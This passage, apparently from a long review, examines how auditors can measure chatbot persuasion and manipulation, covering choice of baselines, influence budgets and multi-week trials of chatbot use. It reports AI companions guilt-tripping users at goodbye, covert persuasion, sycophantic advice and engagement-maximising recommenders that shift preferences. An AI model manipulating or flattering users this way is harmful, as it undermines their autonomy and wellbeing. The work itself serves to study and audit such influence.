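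Telling a model to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques, moral reframing (recasting an argument in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing on personal experiences), did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

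The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, the average number of claims correlated at 0.76 with the average persuasive effect. This correlation isn't comparable to PUPPET's 0.137, which compares individual people. It also rests on only eight averages at a time, and its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. A broader analysis, across all the models, training methods and instructions in the experiments, is more convincing. It found that the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

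So an auditor can sometimes predict influence from transcripts by counting the right feature, such as the number of factual claims. But that count doesn't measure whether the influence is acceptable. It would flag the budgeting chatbot for explaining overdraft fees thoroughly and honestly.

Accuracy looks like a better candidate for a technique list, although false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one version of GPT-4o, instructions to pack in information lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. But when the researchers told a Llama model to make up evidence, it made more false claims and didn't become more persuasive. An auditor who counted falsehoods would be measuring a side effect of attempts to persuade, though falsehoods are worth catching for their own sake.

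### When a listed tactic works

Companion apps provide the best case for technique lists. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) begins by auditing the techniques these apps use when a user says goodbye. In 1,200 conversations across six popular apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. In 37% of these conversations, the companion responded with one of six tactics, which included making the user feel guilty and hinting at something they would miss.

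The researchers then tested these tactics in chats with American adults, in a set of experiments with 3,300 participants in total. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), people stayed longer, sent more messages and wrote more words. Because the researchers controlled which reply people received, companions using more manipulative tactics on a certain kind of user can't explain the result.

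A ratio of 14 can come from a low baseline, since most people do very little after saying goodbye. If they would normally send 0.2 more messages, 14 times as many is 2.8. Still, the tactics clearly affected behaviour, and they are of a kind that already appears on many lists.

These results may differ from DeepMind's because the tactics have to achieve different things. A companion chatbot that says it has one more thing to tell the user only has to hold their attention for another minute, while a chatbot arguing about high-speed rail has to change an opinion, and making the user feel guilty doesn't give them a reason to change it. Timing probably matters too, because the companion's tactics appear when the user is deciding whether to leave.

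Propensity doesn't show that timing. Suppose each conversation with a companion has 30 replies and ends with the user saying goodbye. If 37% of the final replies are manipulative and no others are, propensity is only 1.2%. It could be lower in real data, because users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of the conversations De Freitas and colleagues examined. The goodbye rate passed 50% in some of the longest conversations, so the most engaged users may encounter these tactics most often.

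The extra engagement came from curiosity and from anger at being pressured, not from enjoyment, so some of the additional messages were presumably complaints. The same tactics made people more inclined to leave the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. An auditor who measured only the next few minutes would record a success for the company and miss the harm to both the company and its users.

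### The dispute over what to audit

Shen and colleagues conclude that safety work should move on from detecting tactics to auditing "belief impact". They accept that detectors are useful for finding manipulative language, but they don't think finding it shows how much users have been influenced.

The DeepMind researchers found a similar mismatch and want to keep both measurements. They count manipulation as process harm, so in their view a chatbot does something wrong when it tries to frighten someone into a decision, even if the person ignores it. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) adds that measuring both helps developers understand how manipulation works and design more targeted fixes. The company has used these evaluations to test models including Gemini 3 Pro.

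Auditing belief impact would catch Sabour and colleagues' charming agent whatever tactics it used, but the auditor needs a way to tell harmful changes from helpful ones. PUPPET's researchers could do this because they had written the hidden goals, whereas someone auditing a commercial chatbot doesn't know its goal. Language models also can't yet replace the users in such an audit, because their predictions were too far off.

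Counting failed attempts is justified only if the list identifies real wrongs. If a guilt trip is wrong whether or not it works, then labelling an honest warning as a guilt trip is a false accusation that evidence about outcomes can't correct. The labels aren't yet accurate enough to support such judgments. On a set of borderline replies, DeepMind's judge agreed with ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time.

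The importance of this mismatch depends on the purpose of the audit. A regulator enforcing a ban on listed techniques only needs evidence that one was used. A company that cuts its budgeting chatbot's propensity to use a listed technique from 12% to 2% has removed something objectionable, but this doesn't show that fewer people are being talked into a plan they don't need. To find out, the company could have a second model remove the pressure from the replies shown to a random half of users, then compare the two groups' choices.

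## Choosing the comparison that decides whether an effect is harmful

A company that tests its chatbot with and without pressure learns how many subscriptions the pressure causes, but not how many of them were a mistake. Every experiment on persuasion has this limitation, because people can also change their minds for the better.

A baseline has two uses, which auditors can easily confuse. One is to estimate what users would have thought or done otherwise, which auditors can do with a randomly assigned control group. The other is to judge how users' views could acceptably have changed. Auditors can't settle that from the data because it is a question of values, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, suspect that it has no general answer.

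### Four verdicts on one change of opinion

Suppose average support for a tax on sugary drinks is 40 out of 100. An auditor randomly divides people into four groups. The first discusses the tax with an AI, and its average support ends at 55. The second reads neutral information and ends at 50. The third spends a weekend deliberating with other citizens and ends at 58. The fourth chats about holidays and ends at 42.

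| Baseline | Average support | AI group's difference | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' earlier view | 40 | +15 | The AI group's views changed a lot |
| No AI discussion of the tax | 42 | +13 | The AI caused most of the change |
| Neutral information | 50 | +5 | The AI pushed people further than the facts did |
| Deliberation | 58 | −3 | The AI moved people the right way, but not quite far enough |

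The AI group's score is 55 in every row, so an auditor who picks the baseline after seeing the results can judge the same chatbot harmful or harmless. That is a good reason to choose the baseline beforehand and publish the choice.

### Earlier views and life without the AI

The user's earlier view is the easiest baseline to use, because most experiments already record it and the auditor doesn't need an opinion on the subject. It works well when the earlier view was a considered commitment. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that slowly talks her out of this has overridden an instruction she gave for that situation.

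Using a person's earlier view as the comparison works badly when that view was mistaken or harmful. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt give the example of Charlie, who has unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that served only his initial preferences would encourage those patterns. They also warn that rewarding models for leaving views unchanged might lead the models to stop people from changing their minds, even people who want to.

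Views also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a comparison with no AI accounts for that. But people without AI are usually still exposed to other influences. Without the budgeting chatbot, the overdrawn user might have asked her brother for advice or clicked on an advertisement for a payday loan. The outcome without AI can also be terrible. A chatbot that helps a compulsive gambler stop has a large effect compared with no AI, but the effect is beneficial. In *Constructive Alignment*, a proposal for limiting how AI systems change people's preferences, Kanwal and Tran (2026) acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, discrimination and violence.

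### Neutral information, and control groups that persuade

A neutral-information comparison gives people the relevant facts without a conversation. It suits the budgeting chatbot fairly well. Of the users who read a plain page describing both versions, 10% subscribed, compared with 18% of those who used the chatbot. Something other than the basic facts about the versions probably accounts for the difference.

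A chatbot could influence people more than a page of facts does because it teaches better. Readers can't ask a page follow-up questions, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that their chatbots may have influenced investment choices so strongly because conversation helped people engage with the technical details. The comparison also depends on which facts someone chooses to put on the page. If the page leaves out overdraft fees, a chatbot that mentions them will look pushy by comparison.

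A more serious problem is that the DeepMind study gave its control group one-sided flip cards. In the health experiments, people saw three favourable reviews of one supplement and three critical reviews of the other. The researchers wrote these as comments from a focus group, including one from a customer who was "out cold in 15 minutes" after taking a sleeping tablet. The investment cards looked like analysts' opinions, and the policy cards looked like summaries of search results.

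A chatbot told to manipulate people looked harmless when compared with these cards. It strengthened the health views of 59% of people, while the cards strengthened those of 58%, so the odds ratio was 1.04, where 1 means no difference.

The strength of the cards can also reverse a comparison between domains. The chatbot told only to persuade strengthened more people's views on health (50%) than on investing (42%). But the investment cards strengthened only 17% of people's views, so the chatbot's odds ratio relative to the cards was higher for investing (3.53) than for health (0.73). If the health cards had been as weak as the investment cards, the same chatbot result would have given a health ratio of about 4.9.

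The cards don't fully explain the difference between investing and health. The investing chatbot was also more effective at changing minds in absolute terms, since 62% of people who started on the other side switched, compared with 41% in health. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the baselines could partly explain their results. One-sided cards are a sensible control for testing whether AI persuades better than a leaflet, but they can't show that a chatbot is safe. An auditor could address that by adding a group that sees nothing relevant and reporting the percentages alongside the ratios.

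### Accuracy

For questions of fact, the auditor can check whether users end up closer to the truth. Kanwal and Tran propose this as a rule: a system shouldn't increase the expected error in the factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences. For forecasts, they suggest measures such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gives and what happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). If someone gives a probability *p* and the true probability is *r*, then on average:

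expected Brier score = (*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

The second term is pure chance, which no chatbot can reduce, so the first is the one to measure. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance of overdrawing his account next month, and the true figure is 40%. His avoidable error is the square of the difference, 0.2², or 0.04. A chatbot that raises his estimate to 50% cuts the error to 0.01, while one that frightens him into saying 70% raises it to 0.09. Both chatbots changed his estimate substantially, so telling the useful warning from the scare requires comparing his new estimate with the true figure, not with his earlier one.

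An auditor can't use accuracy to decide whether support for a tax should be 50 or 58, and Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreements from their rule. The result of an accuracy comparison also depends on which beliefs the auditor measures. A chatbot could improve a user's knowledge of ten features of a paid plan and never mention that a free spreadsheet would do the job. The auditor would record ten improvements and miss the omission unless one of the questions was about spreadsheets.

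### Structured deliberation

On contested political questions, an auditor could compare users' views with those people reach after informed discussion with others who disagree. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to measure such views. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss policy proposals in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again.

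Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, judge AI influence by these polls. They reason that political opponents can agree a procedure is fair without agreeing on where opinion should end up. They took results from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, voting, energy, and how chatbots should behave.

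They then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with their model, for ten minutes on average. The rest chatted with their model about travel. Unlike in most persuasion experiments, the models had no instructions to change anyone's mind.

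Even so, on a scale from 0 to 10, the average person's answers on US policy changed by 0.94 points in one direction or the other, and their answers on chatbots by 1.30. Across the proposals, the average changes tended to resemble those in the polls, and this association was statistically significant for both US policy (*p* = 0.02) and chatbots (*p* = 0.01). The travel group showed no significant association on either, which suggests that discussing the topic mattered. However, that group was only a third as large, so its results were noisier.

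The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated them quite differently. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities. An auditor couldn't have used the ratings to tell which model influenced people most.

The polls reduced polarisation, but the AI conversations did not. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations it was 0.03 points wider, a change indistinguishable from zero. The overall spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by 0.10 to 0.11 after people talked to an AI. But the increase wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07), so we can't conclude from the experiment that AI drives people apart. Hewitt and colleagues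 suggest that sycophancy could explain why the AI conversations didn't reduce polarisation, since a chatbot may agree with people where a political opponent would argue, but they didn't test this.

Averages can hide such a difference. Suppose half the people in the sugar tax example belong to a party whose members start at 60, and the other half to one whose members start at 20. Deliberation takes them to 68 and 48, an average of 58. The AI takes them to 85 and 25, an average of 55. The averages are close, but deliberation has narrowed the gap between the parties from 40 points to 20, while the AI has widened it to 60.

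A correlation also ignores the size of the changes. If polls moved support for three proposals by +6, +2 and −4 points, and an AI moved it by +18, +6 and −12, the correlation would be 1 even though the AI had three times the effect. One proposal out of 65 also barely affects the correlation, so it could still be high if a model matched the polls on everything except a question that matters to its owner. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences one by one, and say those that benefit the developer would be especially worrying.

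Kroner Dale and colleagues also warn developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark or treat a correlation of 1 as the goal. They regard a zero or negative correlation as cause for concern and a positive one as some reassurance. The score doesn't show how a model changed people's minds, so a model could move them in the right direction with faulty arguments or incomplete information. A model might also move someone the opposite way from the poll by giving them better information than the poll did, and it would be wrong to penalise that. For these reasons, they want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and of whether models represent different viewpoints fairly.

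The polls have weaknesses too. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and a different random sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently. Results go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. All the participants were American, and the idea that citizens should settle questions by open debate comes from a particular political tradition. Deliberative polls are also little help with private decisions, because nobody has assembled a representative sample of citizens to discuss whether a particular woman should pay for a budgeting app or leave her husband.

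### What users endorse on reflection

For private decisions, the user is the natural judge. An auditor could later explain how the chatbot influenced her and ask whether she is happy with the result. This works well for the false deadline. If she learns that the discount never expired and says she wouldn't have subscribed had she known, the auditor has good evidence of harm without deciding what is good for her.

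This test would be more demanding if the auditor also asked people who changed their minds about the sugar tax to defend their new view. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) raises the concern that people who let an AI form their beliefs may be unable to explain, in their own terms, what they believe and why. Many people can't defend views they have held for decades either, so a control group would have to answer the same question.

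A test that relies on the user's judgment of the result fails if the chatbot has also changed that judgment. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice's assistant learns that soothing her health worries makes her more satisfied than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and sincerely approves, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

One response is to require approval under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call a system's behaviour unambiguously desirable if, under all of those preferences, it is at least as good as the system doing nothing. This standard protects Alice, but it rules out a great deal of behaviour. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Bob, who never wants to see conspiracy theories but would always want to see them if he became a believer. Bob as he is now and Bob as a believer would agree, at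 best, only that the system should leave him alone.

The same numbers also fit a case in which Bob hates running but would love it after a month of training, a change that seems welcome. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to identify the right standard from the formal structure of a case.

Philosophers and economists often appeal to idealised preferences, the ones a person would have with full information, careful reflection, plenty of time and no pressure. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, object that these conditions must also be chosen. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, and they might not accept the preferences they would form in calm reflection as their true ones.

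Franklin and colleagues also point out that people have preferences about how their preferences change. A more practical option for auditors is therefore to ask users in advance which methods they would accept. One user might be glad for the budgeting chatbot to nag her about saving, while another would find it insulting. Each user's answers would form a personal technique list, made before the chatbot could influence it. However, people may not foresee how a method will affect them.

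### A conscientious human adviser

The last candidate is the effect a competent and honest person would have had in the chatbot's place. People already have expectations of doctors, teachers and friends, and chatbots now do some of the same work. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the reference in education, where much of the aim is to change what students know and value.

This baseline is particularly useful for assessing flattery. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites research by Cheng and colleagues showing that several models gave more sycophantic advice than people did. Follow-up experiments found that such advice can reduce people's intentions to act considerately towards others. Suppose a user asks whether she was right to shout at her sister. No neutral information page covers that question, and she may be content with a flattering answer. The auditor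 can identify the problem only by comparing the chatbot's answer with what a sensible friend would have told her.

But human advisers disagree with each other, and some earn commission. The canvassers and debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments can't serve as the baseline because they were competing to change minds. An honest adviser may also know less than the AI. If support for the sugar tax is 48 after people talk to advisers and 55 after they talk to the AI, the extra 7 points could come from undue pressure or better evidence. The auditor would have to read the conversations to find out which.

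### Penalties and budgets for influence

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to build a baseline into recommenders themselves, the AI systems that choose which videos or posts people see. Maximising long-term engagement rewards a recommender for making its users easier to please. They propose naming some preference changes that seem safe and penalising the system for moving users away from them.

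The paper tries two references. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is how those preferences would have developed if the user had seen randomly chosen items, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The distance from a reference is:

distance = total value of the chosen items to the user as they are now − total value of the same items under the reference preferences

Suppose a user has come to enjoy angry political videos and values one at 8. If she would have valued it at 1 after a period of random recommendations, that video adds 7 to the distance between her actual preferences and the ones she would have had.

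To estimate this before launch, the developer trains a model of users on records of past behaviour and simulates how their preferences would change under the new recommender. During training, the system earns credit for items that users would also have valued under the two references. The researchers tested this on simulated users, with the following total scores:

| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under preferences after random items |
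|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Also penalised for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalised recommender scored about 30% lower on engagement and stayed much closer to both references. Some of that closeness follows automatically from the training, which rewarded what the last two columns measure. The researchers had also designed the simulated users so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating them. When the developer had to rely on an estimated model of users, the estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but put the unpenalised one's combined score at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36. A developer with a fixed safety threshold could have approved that recommender by mistake.

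It isn't obvious how to apply this to chatbots. Random videos are an acceptable approximation of a world without recommendations, but giving random replies to someone with an overdraft doesn't correspond to any realistic alternative.

Kanwal and Tran's version is an influence budget. The auditor picks a reference policy, meaning some other way of treating the user, such as doing nothing or providing a human tutor. At each time *t*, the gap Δ(*t*) is the distance between the user's expected preferences with the AI and under the reference policy. The system must satisfy two limits:

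Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every time *t*

*B* is the total budget and δ is a cap on the gap at any one time. Suppose support for the sugar tax over four weeks is 43, 47, 51 and 55 with the AI, and 40, 41, 41 and 42 under the reference policy. The gaps are 3, 6, 10 and 13, which add up to 32. With a budget of 40 and a cap of 12, the AI stays within the budget but exceeds the cap in the fourth week.

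The formula for the cap limits how far apart the two paths are, however slowly they diverged, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. The budget also counts the same gap again in every period, so a lasting difference of 2 points would use up a budget of 40 in 20 weeks, even if it came from the user learning something true and useful. If an auditor estimates the gaps from group averages, shifts in opposite directions cancel out, so the polarising AI in the two-party example could pass.

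The main objection to both proposals is that the result depends on a reference that people can reasonably dispute. With a cap of 4 points, the AI in the original sugar tax example would pass if compared with deliberation but fail if compared with neutral information or no AI. Auditors can apply the formula once they have chosen a reference, but they need a separate argument for that choice.

The researchers largely accept this. Kanwal and Tran leave the reference policy and both limits open, and call these decisions normative commitments. The 2022 recommender paper describes initial preferences as a "very crude" reference and says that its list of safe changes will penalise some harmless systems. Its defence is that ordinary engagement measures put no value on changes in people's preferences, which is also a choice, and one that few people would defend. Critics can at least dispute an explicit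 reference. But the 2024 paper compared eight possible standards, including both of these references, and found that each either left room for undesirable influence or was so cautious that it often recommended doing nothing.

### When measures of wellbeing conflict

Measuring whether users are better off may not avoid these disputes, because an auditor can reach different conclusions about the same person depending on whether they measure satisfaction, self-control or later regret. Suppose Alice has resolved to avoid burgers but asks the assistant to order one on Friday night. If the assistant orders it, she is satisfied but breaks her resolution, and if it refuses, she keeps the resolution but is annoyed. On Sunday she might regret eating the burger or, if the assistant refused, regret missing her only relaxed evening that month.

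*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found such conflicts in a month-long randomised experiment with 2,028 British adults. Some participants talked to a warm model that sought a relationship with them, and others talked to a cooler model that avoided one.

| Measure | Effect of the warmer models |
|---|---|
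| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| How likeable people found the AI | +5.4 points |
| How helpful people found it | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | No significant difference |

An auditor who looked only at mood or likeability would prefer the warmer models. One who was worried about dependence would prefer the cooler ones, and one who measured emotional health would have no reason to prefer either. The measures also conflicted within individuals. Over the month, 23% of participants became sadder about conversations ending while liking the AI less, which the researchers treat as a possible early sign of dependence.

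Whether an effect on wellbeing counts as harm also depends on the baseline. In the same experiment, people who discussed personal and emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. However, they were no worse off than people in a separate study who had a single conversation at the start of the month, while those who discussed politics were slightly better off. On that comparison, the emotional conversations did no damage, but people missed a small benefit they might have had from discussing politics. The second comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

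*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that talking to a chatbot improved people's momentary wellbeing more than writing a journal did, especially when the subject was negative. That result doesn't show whether the chatbot was better than phoning a friend. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. This study compared users who relied on the chatbot to different degrees, and those who relied on it most may have been likely to become lonelier anyway. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

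Later regret seems the most trustworthy of the three measures because it comes after the excitement has passed. But people can regret only what they know about, and the user whom the budgeting chatbot steered away from a free spreadsheet may never discover that it would have worked just as well. She might report high satisfaction, good control over her spending and no regrets, while paying $6 a month that she didn't need to spend.

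## Experiments that follow users for weeks or months

Regret, dependence and lasting changes of mind take time to develop, so an auditor can't measure them at the end of a 14-minute conversation. A longer experiment can show whether an effect persists, whether it accumulates over repeated conversations, whether people form a habit, and whether they recover after they stop using the chatbot. But over several weeks, the comparison between groups can become unreliable in several ways.

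### One conversation followed up, or weeks of use

Researchers can have people talk to a chatbot once and question them again weeks later, or assign them to use it throughout that period. The first design shows whether the conversation's effects last, but it can't measure habit or dependence because participants had no chance to develop either.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, and never made them more confident. An auditor who recorded only which side people were on could miss this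 loss of confidence.

The UK AI Security Institute used the same design to study personal advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked participants two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was 60% even for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations. Yet Luettgau and colleagues found no significant long-term difference in wellbeing between people who received advice and people who had a casual conversation. Some participants would probably have done what the AI suggested anyway, so the 75% doesn't measure its influence.

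How long an effect lasts also determines how far repeated conversations can add up. Suppose each weekly conversation with the budgeting chatbot raises a user's rating of the paid plan by 1 point, and a share *r* of any earlier effect survives each week. After *n* conversations, the total is:

total = 1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.8, about 41% of an effect survives for four weeks, much as in the political experiment. The total reaches 4.2 points after eight conversations and never exceeds 5. Alternatively, 60% of each effect might vanish within days and the other 40% might be permanent. That would also leave 40% after a month, and the total after eight conversations would be similar, at 3.8 points, but after a year of weekly conversations it would be 21 points. Researchers can't distinguish these two patterns with one follow-up at one month, so they need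 several. Both calculations also assume that the fiftieth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful if the chatbot repeats itself.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that directly tested whether the effects of AI persuasion accumulate over time. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

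Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Chance probably doesn't explain such a large gap. If the three groups were equal in size and nobody dropped out, the 95% interval around the covert effect would extend about 0.09 standard deviations in each direction, and less after adjusting for people's earlier views. The covert effect could therefore be zero or three times the estimate, but both are far below 0.36.

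The dose is harder to judge, because the chatbot argued only when the subject arose. People mostly use chatbots for other things. An analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, cited by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found that the most common uses were practical guidance, looking for information, and writing. If the chatbot had no effect on people who never raised the policy, then:

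average effect = share of users who raised it × effect on those users

If only 10% of users had raised economic policy, the effect on them would have been 0.34 standard deviations, about as large as that of the open conversation. If every user had raised it, the effect would have been 0.034. A regulator worried about elections needs the average effect across all users. Judging whether the chatbot can be trusted on economic policy requires the effect on those who asked about it, which researchers could estimate by comparing people in both groups from the first time they raised the subject.

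Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

That conclusion is convincing for a general-purpose chatbot and a policy that people seldom discuss. It may not apply to the budgeting chatbot, whose users discuss money in every conversation and can buy a $6 plan without abandoning a political opinion. Covert influence can also be strong. In Salvi and colleagues' ebook experiment, a chatbot told to hide its intent still got far more people to choose a sponsored title than a search engine did, perhaps because the chatbot was present when they chose.

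How long the effects last matters less to the comparison. The open conversation came after the eight weeks, so its 21-point effect is presumably fresh. If it faded as quickly as the effects in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 8 or 9 points would remain after a month, still far more than 1.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied loneliness and dependence. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). Some of their findings come from comparing these randomly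 assigned groups, and others are correlations.

| Finding | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| People spent longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day) than with text (4.4 minutes) | Random assignment |
| Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time | Random assignment, adjusted for time spent |
| People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those with a free choice | Random assignment, adjusted for time spent |
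| People who spent longer each day were lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less | Correlation |
| Loneliness and socialising both fell over the four weeks | Change over time, with no group that went without a chatbot |

Adjusting for time spent weakens the comparison between voice and text, because the type of chatbot changed how long people used it. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was more enthusiastic than most of the text group, while someone who talked to the engaging voice for six minutes was about average. If more enthusiastic users also tend to be lonelier, text will look worse than voice even if neither affects loneliness. The differences were also small, at most 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 and 0.11 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5.

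The correlation with time spent is the trial's most worrying result, but its cause is unclear. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for changes during the trial. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

The trial is also a weak test of habit and dependence. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and barely changed over the month, so most participants seem to have done roughly what the researchers asked and no more. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so their baseline included any attachment that formed in the first few days.

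Fang and colleagues acknowledge that, with no comparison group that went without a chatbot, the general fall in loneliness could be due to the season or the holidays. A comparison group can also reveal a benefit that doesn't show up in users' own scores. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial of a wellbeing app on three US campuses, distinguishes "boosting" wellbeing from "buffering" it against decline. If students' wellbeing usually falls from 60 to 55 towards the end of term, an app that keeps its users at 60 has helped them, even though their scores haven't changed.

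### A month with a warmer or cooler chatbot

The month-long trial of warmer and cooler models by Kirk and colleagues, run at the UK AI Security Institute, also shows how people's feelings changed from session to session. Participants talked to a model every weekday. The researchers varied its warmth by adjusting its internal activity with a steering vector, applied at five strengths. They also ran a separate study of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, so readers can roughly compare the effects of one conversation with those of a month of conversations.

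In the first session, participants rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants gradually tired of the warmer models and grew to like the cooler ones. Their ratings of the models' helpfulness stayed stable.

Attachment increased over the same period. Participants' sadness about conversations ending rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster for the warmer models, while their feeling that the AI understood them declined. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so an auditor who stopped after three weeks would have missed much of it.

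A single conversation with a warmer model had no significant effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later (+1.3 points, compared with +5.8 after a month of conversations). At the end of each study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. In the month-long trial, 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation. Participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, so the difference in goodbyes could partly reflect differences between the two groups.

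Kirk and colleagues also estimated how many people the warmer models might make dependent. For every 23 people who used a warmer model instead of a cooler one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern comes from survey answers, and people who show it haven't necessarily been harmed. Moderately warm models produced the most attachment, and the warmest put people off, so a trial that compared only the two extremes could have missed the most effective setting.

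### Taking AI away from people who already use it

Giving people a chatbot for a month shows how starting to use one affects them, but many people have already used one for years. To study existing users, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported seeing people in person more often. Two weeks after the trial ended and participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. At this follow-up, the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, although neither difference had been significant when the trial ended. These may be delayed effects, which a trial without a follow-up would have missed.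 Emotional state and general wellbeing didn't change significantly.

A technique audit would be unlikely to find this effect, because every reply participants received from ChatGPT could have been accurate, polite and free of pressure. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The effect most likely occurs because asking an AI for help replaces asking a friend or colleague. About 8% of the two-week group said, without being specifically asked, that they had turned to other people for help they would normally have sought from AI.

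The result also casts some doubt on a causal reading of Fang and colleagues' correlation. If time with a chatbot makes people lonely, the heaviest users should gain the most from stopping. But the benefit didn't depend on how long people usually spent with AI each day. It was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, perhaps because AI had become a bigger part of their routines or because early adopters differ in other ways.

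The effects on loneliness were small, and participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight. They had all agreed to do without AI for $40 a week, so the results may not apply to people who would find that unbearable.

### What can go wrong over several weeks

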